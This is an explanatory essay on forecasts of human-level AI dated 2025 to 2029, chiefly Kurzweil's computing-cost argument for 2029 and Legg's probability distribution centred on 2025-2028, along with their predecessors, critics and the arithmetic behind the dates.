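# Forecasts of human-level AI for 2025 to 2029 and the dispute over their credibility

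## What was forecast for 2025 to 2029, and what the terms mean

Human-level artificial intelligence is a machine that can do the mental work most people can do. Forecasters define it differently, and they have predicted dates for it since at least the 1960s. Around 2010, a few favoured the second half of the 2020s. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer, expected a computer to pass for a person in written conversation by 2029. Shane Legg, a machine-learning researcher in London who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, thought 2025 was the most likely single year. Ben Goertzel, who led OpenCog, an open-source project to build a general AI, had a plan with milestones, and in 2018 he half-jokingly gave the date as 8 December 2026. Most of their colleagues thought such dates were far too early, or that nobody could predict a date at all.

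### What would arrive

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to learn and perform a wide range of cognitive tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess or only reads handwriting. Goertzel popularised the term, according to *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (2024). Most forecasters use it as a synonym for human-level AI, but usage varies. The World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans*, a report on a 2018 conference in Prague, describes human-level AI as "the last stop before true AGI or the same thing", depending on who is asked.

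Kurzweil ties human-level AI to the Turing test, in which a judge converses in text and must tell the machine from a human. He wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that a computer that passes would show "intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans". Alan Turing, who proposed the test in 1950, did not say how to run it, so its difficulty depends on the rules. Kurzweil has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who holds that no computer will pass by 2029. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out their terms. In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil calls those terms much harder than other versions of the test. He adds that a machine good enough to pass would have to hide some of its strengths, because solving any mathematical problem instantly would give it away. He told the radio programme Science Friday that his 1999 prediction for 2029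 had also covered AGI, meaning a computer that can do anything a human can do, which is a broader standard than holding a convincing conversation.

Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Because the definition depends on effects, a system could qualify without thinking like a person, and one that does think like a person might not qualify, for example because it costs too much. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) judged that the largest supercomputers of the day were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's power, but he doubted that anyone would use a $20 million machine to do what millions of people could already do. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000.

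An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI improves AI, and each improvement speeds up the next. A singularity is the period that would follow, when machine intelligence improves so fast that nobody can foresee what comes next. The word comes from mathematics, where 1/x has a singularity at zero because it grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. Kurzweil uses the word as a metaphor and expects growth rates to stay finite, though high enough to transform human life irreversibly. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, used it for the point at which "our models must be discarded", and he thought superhuman intelligence essential to it. Others, including the philosopher David Chalmers in *The Singularity*, treat the singularity and the intelligence explosion as the same thing.

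Chalmers also separates the stages, using "AI" for human-level intelligence, "AI+" for anything greater, and "AI++" for intelligence as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond a mouse. He expects AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+, unless something such as a catastrophe or a lack of interest intervenes. He says shorter timescales are possible, but on this timetable AI++ could arrive a lifetime after human-level AI.

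Kurzweil's forecasts most clearly separate human-level AI from the singularity, dating them sixteen years apart. *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* (Galeon and Reedy, 2017) reports an interview in which he gave 2029 for human levels of intelligence and 2045 for the singularity, when people would multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. (In the 2024 book the figure is millions.) *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by the research group AI Impacts, reconstructs how he reached the later date. He put the combined capacity of all human brains at about 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second. He estimated that the computers built each year would roughly equal that capacity by the early 2030s and exceed it a billion times by the mid-2040s. He placed the singularity in the 2040s because he did not think the early 2030s would change human capability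 deeply enough to count as one.

### The forms a forecast takes

The simplest timeline forecast gives a single date, either as a deadline or as a particular year. A machine that arrived in 2024 would satisfy a forecast of "by 2029", but a forecast of "in 2025" would be wrong if the machine came earlier or later. Forecasts in relative terms cause more trouble, because the deadline moves back each time someone repeats "within thirty years". The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making thirty-year claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He did not put a probability on that range.

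Other forecasters spread their belief over many years as a probability distribution, and then report a few numbers that describe it. The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event as likely as not to have happened. The mean, or expected value, is the average of all the years, each weighted by its probability. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance to 2025, 30% to 2030 and 30% to 2045. The mode is 2025 and the median is 2030, while the mean is

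0.4 × 2025 + 0.3 × 2030 + 0.3 × 2045 = 2032.5.

One set of beliefs thus yields three "predictions" spread over more than seven years. The late years affect the mean most, because 2045 is much further from the mode than 2030 is. If a forecaster gives some chance to "never", the forecast has no finite mean, but it still has a median as long as that chance is below one half.

In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post from the turn of 2010, Legg wrote that he had predicted "roughly human level AGI" for 2025 throughout the previous ten years. He then worked out his beliefs more systematically and found a mode of about 2025 and a mean of 2028. He stressed that he had not become more pessimistic, and attributed the later mean to the probability he gave to the years from 2030 to 2040. His 90% credible interval, the range of dates he thought 90% likely to contain the event, ran from 2018 to 2036,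 so the absence of human-level AGI in 2025 would not have refuted his forecast.

A roadmap forecast is a project plan with milestones for each year or period, and it usually depends on resources. Goertzel made forecasts of this kind around 2010. In *What would it take to move rapidly* (2010), he answered enthusiasts who asked whether fast progress towards AGI would need a "Manhattan Project" or something smaller. He described the smallest team that could make reasonably fast progress, and said his answer had hardly changed in five years. At the time his company, Novamente, could pay for only a small amount of work on OpenCog. A roadmap forecast isn't tested if the funding never arrives, which makes it hard to score alongside forecasts that only give a date.

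### Predecessors

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 paper by the British statistician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century, which puts his median estimate no later than 2000. Vinge quoted both passages in 1993 but moved the date to between 2005 and 2030, largely because of the steady growth of computer hardware. His forecast covered more than AI in the usual sense, since he named four routes to superhuman intelligence: intelligent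 computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain.

Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that when he began work on computer vision in the early 1970s, the orthodox view was that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. He came to think the machines were far too slow, and tried to measure by how much. His 1998 estimate starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which makes about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 trillion (10<sup>14</sup>)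 instructions per second. Extending the trend in computer prices, Moravec expected cheap hardware of that power in the 2020s. He allowed longer for intelligence, and in his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots* he expected robot brains of the same power to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

### Why dates had a bad name by 2010

By then AI had a long record of disappointed hopes. In the late 1940s, the first modern computers led Turing and the mathematician John von Neumann to hope that science might soon understand thinking well enough to duplicate it. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) found human performance in most areas "as elusive as ever", although researchers had spent thousands of person-years on the problem over the previous decade. In 1999 he wrote that robotics had failed "rather completely" to live up to early predictions. Good's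 deadline for an ultraintelligent machine passed in 2000 without anyone having built one.

Moravec's dates had also moved. In 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble enough computing power in about ten years. By the end of the decade no such programme was coming, and he allowed about twenty years for a supercomputer, given an effort like the one behind the weapons laboratories. By the mid-1980s even that looked unlikely, so he used ordinary price trends to project a $10,000 machine by about 2020 or 2030. His estimate of the power needed also rose, from one trillion operations per second in 1974 to 10 trillion in the mid-1980s and 100 trillion in the 1990s. Each revision had a stated reason, and the early dates depended on spending that never happened, but to an outsider it could look like another forecast being postponed.

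A researcher who published a date therefore took a professional risk. Legg wrote, in reply to comments on his 2010 forecast, that most of the AGI researchers he knew had almost no presence on the internet and kept the term out of their papers "for fear of being labelled a crank" in their academic circles. Kurzweil, an inventor who sold books to the general public, had less to lose, but IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* described him as "famous (or notorious)" for his forecasts. The dates published around 2010 came from the few people willing to be mocked for them, so they show little about what quieter colleagues believed.

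The main forecasts, with those of the predecessors for comparison, were these:

| Who | When made | Date or range | What would arrive, in the forecaster's words | Conditions attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good, as quoted by Vinge | 1965 | Within the twentieth century, "more probable than not" | "an ultraintelligent machine" | None stated with the date |
| Vinge | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | "greater than human intelligence" | Hardware keeps improving at its steady pace |
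| Moravec | 1998 | The 2020s | "computers suitable for humanlike robots" | Computing continues to get cheaper at the rate of the 1990s |
| Kurzweil, human-level AI | 1999; repeated in 2005 and 2024 | By 2029 | Computers that "pass the Turing test" | Both the hardware and the software to emulate human intelligence are ready |
| Kurzweil, singularity | 2005; repeated in 2024 | Around 2045 | A period in which "human life will be irreversibly transformed" | Exponential trends in information technology continue |
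| Legg, in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* | Turn of 2010 | Mode 2025, mean 2028, 90% credible interval 2018 to 2036 | "roughly human level AGI" | None |
| Goertzel, OpenCog roadmap | Around 2010 | Milestones by period, in place of one year | "AGI" | Money for a dedicated team, as in *What would it take to move rapidly* |
| Goertzel, reported by the World Economic Forum | 2018 | 8 December 2026, his 60th birthday; more seriously, in "less than ten years" | "human-level AI" | None; the exact day came in a round of answers given mostly for fun |

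## Kurzweil's argument for 2029

Kurzweil gets his date by comparing the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys with that of a human brain. The amount that money buys has grown exponentially for a century, so it must eventually match the brain's, which stays constant, and he expected this to happen around 2020. Brain scanning improves at a similar pace, and he allows about another decade for engineers to learn from it how the brain's software works. He set out most of this case in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), repeated it in 2002 for his bet with Mitch Kapor, and gave the longest version in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he revised some of the numbers.

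### Why computing should keep getting cheaper

The law of accelerating returns is Kurzweil's claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. In his contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he pointed out that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, while later engineers used computers to work out many details of the next design. Cheaper computing also attracts more spending, so he expects the growth rate itself to rise.

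Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how many instructions per second $1,000 bought in constant dollars. The points curve upwards on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth would make a straight line. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

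Kurzweil sorts the machines on the chart into five "paradigms", or methods of building computers: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the last of them. Each paradigm follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as it nears its limits. Engineers then move to another method. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, and thought that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, would take over.

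Kurzweil uses the succession of paradigms to answer people who say that exponential growth always runs out, as it does when rabbits reach a new habitat and eventually exhaust the food. He accepts this for any single paradigm, but thinks the physical limits on computing as a whole are too far off to matter this century. Engineers had found a new method four times, so he expected by induction that they would find a fifth.

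A small model in the 2001 essay makes the assumptions explicit. Let V be the speed of computers per unit of cost, and W the world's knowledge of how to build them. Kurzweil supposes that speed is proportional to knowledge, V = aW, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the computing available, dW/dt = bV. Together these give

dW/dt = abW,

and the solution is exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, W grows faster than exponentially, as his data did. The crucial assumption is that twice the knowledge brings twice the rate of discovery. Suppose instead that discoveries get harder to make, so that with constant spending the rate rises only with the square root of W. Then W grows like t<sup>2</sup>, and the exponential disappears. Kurzweil considers his assumption conservative, because independent improvements multiply one another's effects. For computing in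 the twentieth century, the data were on his side.

Kurzweil applies the law to all of technology and to biological evolution. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accuses him of picking examples that fit and leaving out technologies that don't. One reader replied with the example of aircraft, whose speed record for manned flight dated from 1976. The complaint is fair as applied to the general law, but the 2029 date requires only that computing and brain scanning keep improving exponentially for two or three more decades.

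### How much computing a brain does

In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity by counting its parts. He assumed 100 billion neurons with an average of 1,000 connections each. Most of the computation, in his view, happens in the connections, at about 200 calculations per second:

10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>3</sup> × 200 = 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second.

In the 2005 book he instead worked from function, taking the amount of computing a program uses to do the job of one brain region and scaling it up to the whole brain. Moravec's estimate of 10<sup>14</sup>, based on the retina, used this method. The neuroscientist Lloyd Watts, who modelled parts of the human auditory system, estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10<sup>11</sup> calculations per second. The regions responsible contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain would need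 about 10<sup>14</sup>. Researchers at the University of Texas simulated 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum, a region that helps to coordinate movement, using about 10<sup>8</sup> calculations per second. That is 10<sup>4</sup> per neuron, or 10<sup>15</sup> for the whole brain. Kurzweil adopted 10<sup>16</sup> to be cautious.

All these programs imitate brain regions that handle sight, sound or movement, not planning or reasoning, so the estimates rest on the assumption that the regions for planning and reasoning do about as much computing for their size. The figure of 10<sup>16</sup> also covers only a machine that does what brains do in general. Kurzweil allowed 10<sup>19</sup> for copying a particular person's memories and personality, which he thought might require simulating the connections in detail. The higher figure would also apply to ordinary intelligence if it depends on the same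 detail.

Kurzweil has not always given the same number. In an interview about his 2024 book, he told Science Friday that he had reckoned on "about a trillion calculations per second", or 10<sup>12</sup>. He may have been counting what one dollar buys rather than what a thousand dollars buy, which would explain most of the difference.

### Where the lines cross

Suppose $1,000 buys C calculations per second in the starting year, the amount doubles every T years, and the brain does B. The two meet after

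T × log<sub>2</sub>(B / C) years.

Kurzweil estimated that personal computers in about 2005 performed a little over 10<sup>9</sup> calculations per second. His estimate for the brain is ten million times as large, a difference of 23.3 doublings. At one doubling a year, $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing in 2028.

Kurzweil's own projection reached 10<sup>16</sup> earlier, by 2025, because he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. He also saw shortcuts. Chips designed for one repetitive calculation, like those in video-game machines, could provide a thousand times as much computing for the money, which he thought would save about eight years. People could also use the idle capacity of computers on the internet, which was at least 99% of the total. With these shortcuts in mind, he called 2020 a reasonable date. In 2001 he had arrived at 2023, partly by assuming that the simple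 calculations in a neural network cost at least a hundred times less than those of an ordinary processor. These adjustments matter to the forecast because reaching 10<sup>16</sup> in 2020 rather than 2028 leaves nine years for the software instead of one.

An error in the brain estimate moves the date very little, because only the logarithm of B enters the formula. A factor of ten is worth 3.3 doublings and a factor of a hundred 6.6. Starting from 10<sup>9</sup> in 2005, the crossing years are:

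| Calculations per second the brain does | Crossing year if computing doubles every year | Crossing year if it doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>14</sup> | 2022 | 2030 |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 2025 | 2035 |
| 10<sup>16</sup> (Kurzweil's estimate) | 2028 | 2040 |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 2032 | 2045 |
| 10<sup>18</sup> | 2035 | 2050 |

Kurzweil relies heavily on exponential growth in computing to limit the effect of errors in his estimate of the brain's computing capacity. If that estimate were too low by a factor of a thousand, he wrote, the singularity would come only about eight years later, and a factor of a billion would delay it by only about twenty-one years. A fixed doubling time of one year would give delays of about ten and thirty years, but his are shorter because he assumes the doubling time shrinks. The objection that nobody knows how much computing the brain does is therefore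 weak, unless the objector thinks the estimate is off by many powers of ten.

The doubling time matters much more, since it multiplies everything else. Eighteen months is a realistic alternative. In the same book, Kurzweil compared a computer he had used in 1967 with his machine of about 2004 and got a doubling time of 18.5 months, before allowing for improvements in memory, software and communications. At about that rate, $1,000 doesn't buy a brain's worth of computing until 2040. That alone doesn't refute the forecast, because a laboratory can spend more than $1,000. A million dollars buys a thousand times as much computing, equivalent to about ten doublings, which moves the date from 2040 to 2025. Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach 10<sup>16</sup> early in the 2010s, so on his timetable researchers would have enough computing long before households did.

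### Where the software comes from

In 2001 Kurzweil called fast enough hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for machine intelligence. He expected the rest to come mainly from reverse engineering the brain, which means finding out how each region works and building something that works the same way.

Kurzweil's argument depended on better brain scans. Researchers could already cut a frozen brain into very thin slices and record the neurons and connections in each, but far too slowly to cover a whole human brain. Scanners that work from outside the skull, such as MRI machines, were gaining resolution with each generation. He expected that by about 2030, robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and scan it from inside. He cited the sequencing of the human genome as a precedent, because the basic technology existed at the start and mainly needed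 to become faster and cheaper.

Kurzweil argues that the brain's design is far simpler than the brain itself. A full record of one brain would take thousands of trillions of bytes, but the genome contains the design in about a billion. Most of those are repetition, so he put the real content at 100 million bytes or less. The brain acquires the rest of its complexity by interacting with the world. On this view, engineers need only the principles on which each region works, and a machine built on them could learn the rest as a child does. His best example was Watts's auditory model, which was already running as software that could locate and identify sounds. In 2006 he expected researchers to understand the principles of all the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years.

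The genome argument limits how long a description of the brain's design needs to be, but not how long people will take to find it, and a short program can be very hard to discover. The scanning robots would also arrive around 2030, a year too late for the 2029 forecast, so the software would have to come from cruder scans or from another source.

Kurzweil allowed for sources other than brain research. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) conceded that brain research had contributed little to AI until recently, and described his analysis of it as something like "an existence proof" that the software was a couple of decades away. In 2001 he had also described training very large neural networks to understand language, then having them read all the world's books, magazines and journals. He had thought copying the brain was more compelling, but developers of language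 models in the 2020s did something much closer to this than to copying the brain.

*The Singularity Is Near* arrives at 2029 by allowing about a decade for software after the hardware becomes affordable around 2020. The decade is the least certain number in the argument, because Kurzweil can extrapolate the resolution of scanners but has no comparable measure of how well people understand what they scan. In 2011 he defended this step against Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, who thought the understanding would come much more slowly.

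### Why he thinks other people's dates are too late

Kurzweil thinks most forecasters misjudge exponential growth. A short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight, so people assume the pace of the last few years will continue. He calls this the "intuitive linear" view. It leads people to expect too much in the short term, because they leave out necessary details, and too little in the long term.

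The opening chapters of the 2005 book illustrate the mistake with a lake. Its owner watches the lily pads for months, sees that they cover less than 1% of the water, and goes on holiday. The pads double every few days, and while he is away, seven more doublings increase them 128-fold, covering the lake and killing the fish.

Kurzweil's best real example is the human genome. In 1990, after a year of work, biochemists had sequenced one ten-thousandth of it. At that pace, the whole genome would take 10,000 years. If the amount they sequenced each year doubled, the total after n years would be (2<sup>n</sup> − 1)/10,000 of the genome, and they would finish during the fourteenth year. The project produced its complete sequence in 2003. Kurzweil also cites the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who scorned computer chess in 1992 and lost to a computer five years later.

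Kurzweil can therefore agree with a sceptic about how much work remains and still give a much earlier date. He recalled a Nobel laureate who dismissed the prospect of self-replicating nanomachines within a hundred years. Kurzweil thought a hundred years was about right at the pace of 2001, but he believed the pace was doubling every decade, so the work would take only 25 calendar years. Doubling once a decade gives 30 years, but he gets 25 because he thinks the acceleration is itself speeding up. According to TWiT, the company behind the podcast Intelligent Machines, experts at a Stanford conference in 2000 put AGI a hundred years away. That forecast becomes 2025 under Kurzweil's conversion, or 2030 with simple doubling.

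This argument works only if the experts had assumed a constant pace. Someone who understood exponential growth in computing might still predict that it would take a hundred years, because they thought faster computers would do little to speed up the understanding of intelligence.

### Kelly's objection

The technology writer Kevin Kelly used the shape of the exponential curve to argue against Kurzweil in a 2006 essay, *The Singularity Is Always Near*, on his website The Technium. On an ordinary chart, exponential growth looks almost vertical at the end, wherever the chart stops. Adding another decade makes the steep part look nearly flat and puts a new steep part at the end. Kelly wrote that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that a singularity was about to happen. Kelly also reproduced a chart of major events in evolution and technology that Kurzweil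 had ended some decades before the present. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended it to the present, it seemed to show a singularity already happening.

Kurzweil compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, a boundary that is hard to see past. He agreed that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same at every point, but argued that its effects depend on the level it has reached. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million. The curve looks the same on a logarithmic chart, but the consequences were far greater.

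Kurzweil rejected Drum's extension as "utterly invalid" because the chart had logarithmic scales on both axes. On a logarithmic scale of years before the present, the present is infinitely far along the axis, so the line runs towards it whichever year the chart's author calls "now". Kurzweil would extend a trend only on a chart with a linear time axis, and only where some technology is available to keep the trend going.

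Kurzweil has the stronger argument about the 2029 date. Kelly's objection works against claims based on how the curve looks, such as Kurzweil's statement that technology is reaching the "knee of the curve". Where an exponential appears to have a knee depends only on the scale of the chart. But the date when computers pass a fixed threshold of 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second doesn't depend on how anyone draws the chart.

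The objection is stronger against the 2045 forecast, which depends on what AI Impacts calls "a guess" at how much computing it would take to disrupt society. Kelly has not changed his mind either. He reposted the essay twenty years later and added that a technological singularity is "an ongoing illusion".

### Keeping to 2029

In Wired's *Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders and AI ethics*, Kurzweil recalled that his first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, had predicted a machine able to pass the Turing test between the early 2020s and the late 2030s. Ten years later, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he settled on 2029. He has kept that date since, although he moved his estimate of when hardware would match the human brain from 2023 in the 2001 essay to about 2020 in the 2005 book. The calculation supports the late 2020s in general but doesn't single out 2029.

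In *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, O'Keefe (2013) asked Kurzweil how long it would take to build a functioning artificial brain. Kurzweil replied that he had "consistently said 2029". He added that people still had an edge in emotional intelligence, which he counts as part of the task. In June 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who expects no AGI by 2029, reported that Kurzweil had moved his forecast to perhaps 2032. In an e-mailed correction that Marcus (2024) published, Kurzweil said he had "not revised and not redefined" the prediction and still meant AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can. He said that writing as well as the best human poets was a higher standard and might take longer. He gave 2029 again on Intelligent Machines in 2025.

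## Legg's probability distribution around 2025 to 2028

Shane Legg took the starting point of his forecast from Kurzweil. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he first formed his beliefs around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book persuaded him that computing power and the world's data would keep growing exponentially for decades. Legg and Kurzweil's agreement on the late 2020s is therefore weaker evidence than two independent forecasts would be.

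Kurzweil and Legg differ on where the software comes from. Kurzweil expected engineers to learn how each of the brain's several hundred regions works. Legg wanted only a rough outline from neuroscience and expected machine learning to supply the hardest part. He made this case in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, which he wrote in December 2009 while working with neuroscientists at University College London.

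### Computing stops being the obstacle

Legg plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over fifty years in FLOPS (floating-point operations per second), as measured by LINPACK, a test of how fast a machine solves a large set of linear equations. A machine of 20 petaFLOPS (2 × 10<sup>16</sup>) was due in a little over a year, and IBM was discussing an exaFLOPS machine (10<sup>18</sup>) for 2019. An increase of that size in about eight years requires speed to double every 17 months. Legg predicted about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOPS by 2020 and 10<sup>20</sup> before 2030. He had always been a little sceptical of Kurzweil's claim that the growth rate was rising. His data now gave the claim some support, but he doubted that the rise would last much longer.

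Legg concluded that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore". The post gives no figure for the brain, but on Kurzweil's estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, an exaFLOPS machine would match a hundred brains. That margin allows for an estimate that is too low or an inefficient program. Legg also valued extra computing power because it lets researchers try more algorithms.

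He had also noticed that graphics cards suited this work. A desktop computer with two expensive cards could multiply matrices at about 10<sup>13</sup> FLOPS, and a recent paper had reported that weaker cards trained one kind of large neural network about a hundred times as fast as an ordinary processor.

One reader objected that the brain runs on 30 watts, which he thought suggested that computer designers were on the wrong path altogether. Legg replied that a processor's energy use rises with the square of its frequency. A core running at a tenth of the speed uses a hundredth of the energy, so a hundred such cores use as much energy as the original and do ten times the work, if the task can be split into many parallel parts. Neurons fire only hundreds of times a second, while processors run at billions of cycles a second, and he thought this explained much of the brain's energy efficiency.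 Graphics cards were a step in the same direction, though still many orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain.

### Hints from neuroscience

With hardware no longer an obstacle, the remaining question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. Legg thought the brain was already "a fairly sensible looking AGI design", and that neuroscientists understood one part of it well, namely reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward.

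More exactly, Legg wrote that the brain uses a form of temporal difference learning, which learns from changes in expectation. Let V be the total reward an agent expects from its present situation. It takes a step, receives a reward r, and now expects V′ from its new situation. Its prediction error is

δ = r + γV′ − V,

where γ is a number at or just below 1 that discounts later rewards. The agent then adjusts its estimate of the old situation by a fraction of δ. Suppose an animal expects 5 units of food, turns a corner without finding any, and sees something that raises its expectation to 8. With γ = 1 the error is 3, and next time the animal will expect more before it reaches the corner. It has learned something without having to wait for the meal.

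Neuroscientists had not settled which version of reinforcement learning the brain uses. In an actor-critic system, one component estimates how good each situation is, and the errors in its estimates train another component that chooses actions. Q-learning and Sarsa both estimate the value of each action directly. Q-learning assumes that the agent will choose the best action at the next step, while Sarsa uses the action it actually chooses. Legg saw evidence for all three and expected the answer to become clearer in a year or so. He also listed features that engineers would recognise, such as switching between habit and planning, and extra internal rewards for informative cues. When he asked leading researchers whether they would understand the brain's reinforcement learning within ten years, they told him they already had a good idea of how it worked.

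In the comments, Legg explained that each such fact helps to predict when AGI will arrive because it is a hint about what a working design can contain. The brain's use of reinforcement learning, for example, suggested that the method was relevant to AGI, although people had told him for years that it was unrelated. He wrote that as hints accumulate, the space of designs known to contain a working one "contracts exponentially". If each hint ruled out half of the remaining candidates, ten hints would leave about one in a thousand.

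That arithmetic works only if each new hint removes a fixed share of what the earlier ones left. Legg's hints mostly concerned reinforcement learning, for which machine learning already had textbook algorithms, and gave little information about the parts nobody understood. Another reader had gone through a fair number of neuroscience papers that year without finding anything distinctly useful for AGI, and complained that there was never a timeline for when things would become clearer.

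### The cortex

Legg agreed that the difficult part was the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which handles much of perception, language and planning. He could not tell how much real progress researchers were making on it. More detailed wiring diagrams were on the way, but he did not think wiring alone would explain much. Observing the cortex in action would help more, but the available methods were limited, and even with better ones researchers would still have to interpret the results. He expected research on the cortex to contribute little to AGI for at least five years.

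His solution was to go around them. Within ten years, he guessed, machine learning would produce "hierarchical temporal generative models" powerful enough to do the cortex's job in an AGI. A generative model learns the patterns in its data well enough to produce more of the same. A temporal one handles sequences, such as speech or video, and a hierarchical one has layers, with the higher layers representing more abstract features. Legg named several candidates:

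- Deep belief networks are stacks of layers that researchers train one at a time, each learning to reproduce the patterns in the layer below.
- Temporal graphical models describe how uncertain quantities depend on one another over time.
- Liquid computation feeds a signal into a fixed network whose activity echoes recent inputs, and trains only a simple readout.
- Slow feature analysis looks for features that change slowly, because the identity of an object usually changes less often than the pixels that depict it.

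Legg called this a guess, and the date depends on it more than on anything else in the post. The programs of the time gave modest evidence for it. In *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, the blogger David Wood (2009) summarised a talk Legg gave in London that October. Legg described MC-AIXI, a general learning program that had taught itself noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors, small mazes and a simple Pac-Man. Draughts was next, then chess.

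According to Wood, Legg also predicted in the talk that by the early 2020s desktop computers would reach a petaFLOPS, and researchers would have powerful learning algorithms and a fair understanding of reinforcement learning in the brain. Many groups would then build brain-like designs. The most promising designs would get time on exaFLOPS supercomputers, a thousand times as fast as the desktop machines, and an almost human-level program might suddenly become superhuman. Legg called this the Halloween Scenario because he expected that there would still be no practical theory of how to make such a machine safe.

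None of the four methods Legg listed became the basis of the large language models of the 2020s, but his general description fits those models well. They have many layers, learn from sequences, and generate text by predicting what comes next. In the interview with Patel, he compared a language model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, to the synapses of the cortex, and its current context to working memory. He thought the models still lacked anything like the hippocampus, which lets a person hear a name once and remember it the next day.

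Legg gave Patel a somewhat different argument for his forecast from the one he had made in 2009. As computing and data grow, he said, algorithms that can use more of both become more valuable, so people have a stronger incentive to find them. Better algorithms in turn make computing and data more valuable, which attracts investment. He had also worked out that during the 2020s it should become possible to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he thought that would begin to make AGI possible.

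This argument describes what happened better than the one from neuroscience, but Legg's reasoning in the December 2009 post doesn't include the growth of data. He may have held both views all along, or he may have emphasized the one that better fit events in hindsight.

Legg's earlier work provides some evidence in his favour. His 2008 doctoral thesis suggested that filling in missing words could measure intelligence, and developers train language models on a very similar task. The thesis drew on AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by his supervisor, Marcus Hutter. AIXI combines an ideal method of predicting sequences, which no computer can carry out exactly, with a search for the actions that bring the most reward. Legg concluded from AIXI that a very good sequence predictor provides most of what a general agent needs.

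### What his numbers imply

On 31 December 2011, Legg wrote that he was leaving his forecast unchanged and described it as a log-normal distribution with its mode in 2025 and its mean in 2028, assuming "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war".

A quantity has a log-normal distribution if its logarithm follows a bell curve. This suits waiting times, which cannot be negative and sometimes turn out very long. Two parameters, μ and σ, fix the whole curve, so Legg's two dates are enough to recover the rest. Counting from the start of 2012, the mode is 13 years away and the mean 16:

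mode = exp(μ − σ²) = 13

mean = exp(μ + σ²/2) = 16

Dividing the second equation by the first gives exp(3σ²/2) = 16/13, so σ² is about 0.138, σ about 0.37 and μ about 2.70. The median is exp(μ), or 14.9 years, which is near the end of 2026. The central 90% runs from exp(μ − 1.645σ) to exp(μ + 1.645σ), or 8.1 to 27.5 years, which is roughly 2020 to 2039. The exact month of the median means little, because taking each date as the middle of its year instead of the start would move it to about the middle of 2027.

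In 2011, Legg also gave an interviewer three dates, for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence. The table compares them with his other figures. It is based on the assumption that his 90% interval from 2009 left a 5% probability on each side, which the post does not specify.

| Chance that human-level AI has arrived | December 2009 post | 2011 interview | Log-normal of 31 December 2011 |
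|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2018 | not given | 2020 |
| 10% | not given | 2018 | 2021 |
| 50% | not given | 2028 | end of 2026 |
| 90% | not given | 2050 | 2036 |
| 95% | 2036 | not given | 2039 |

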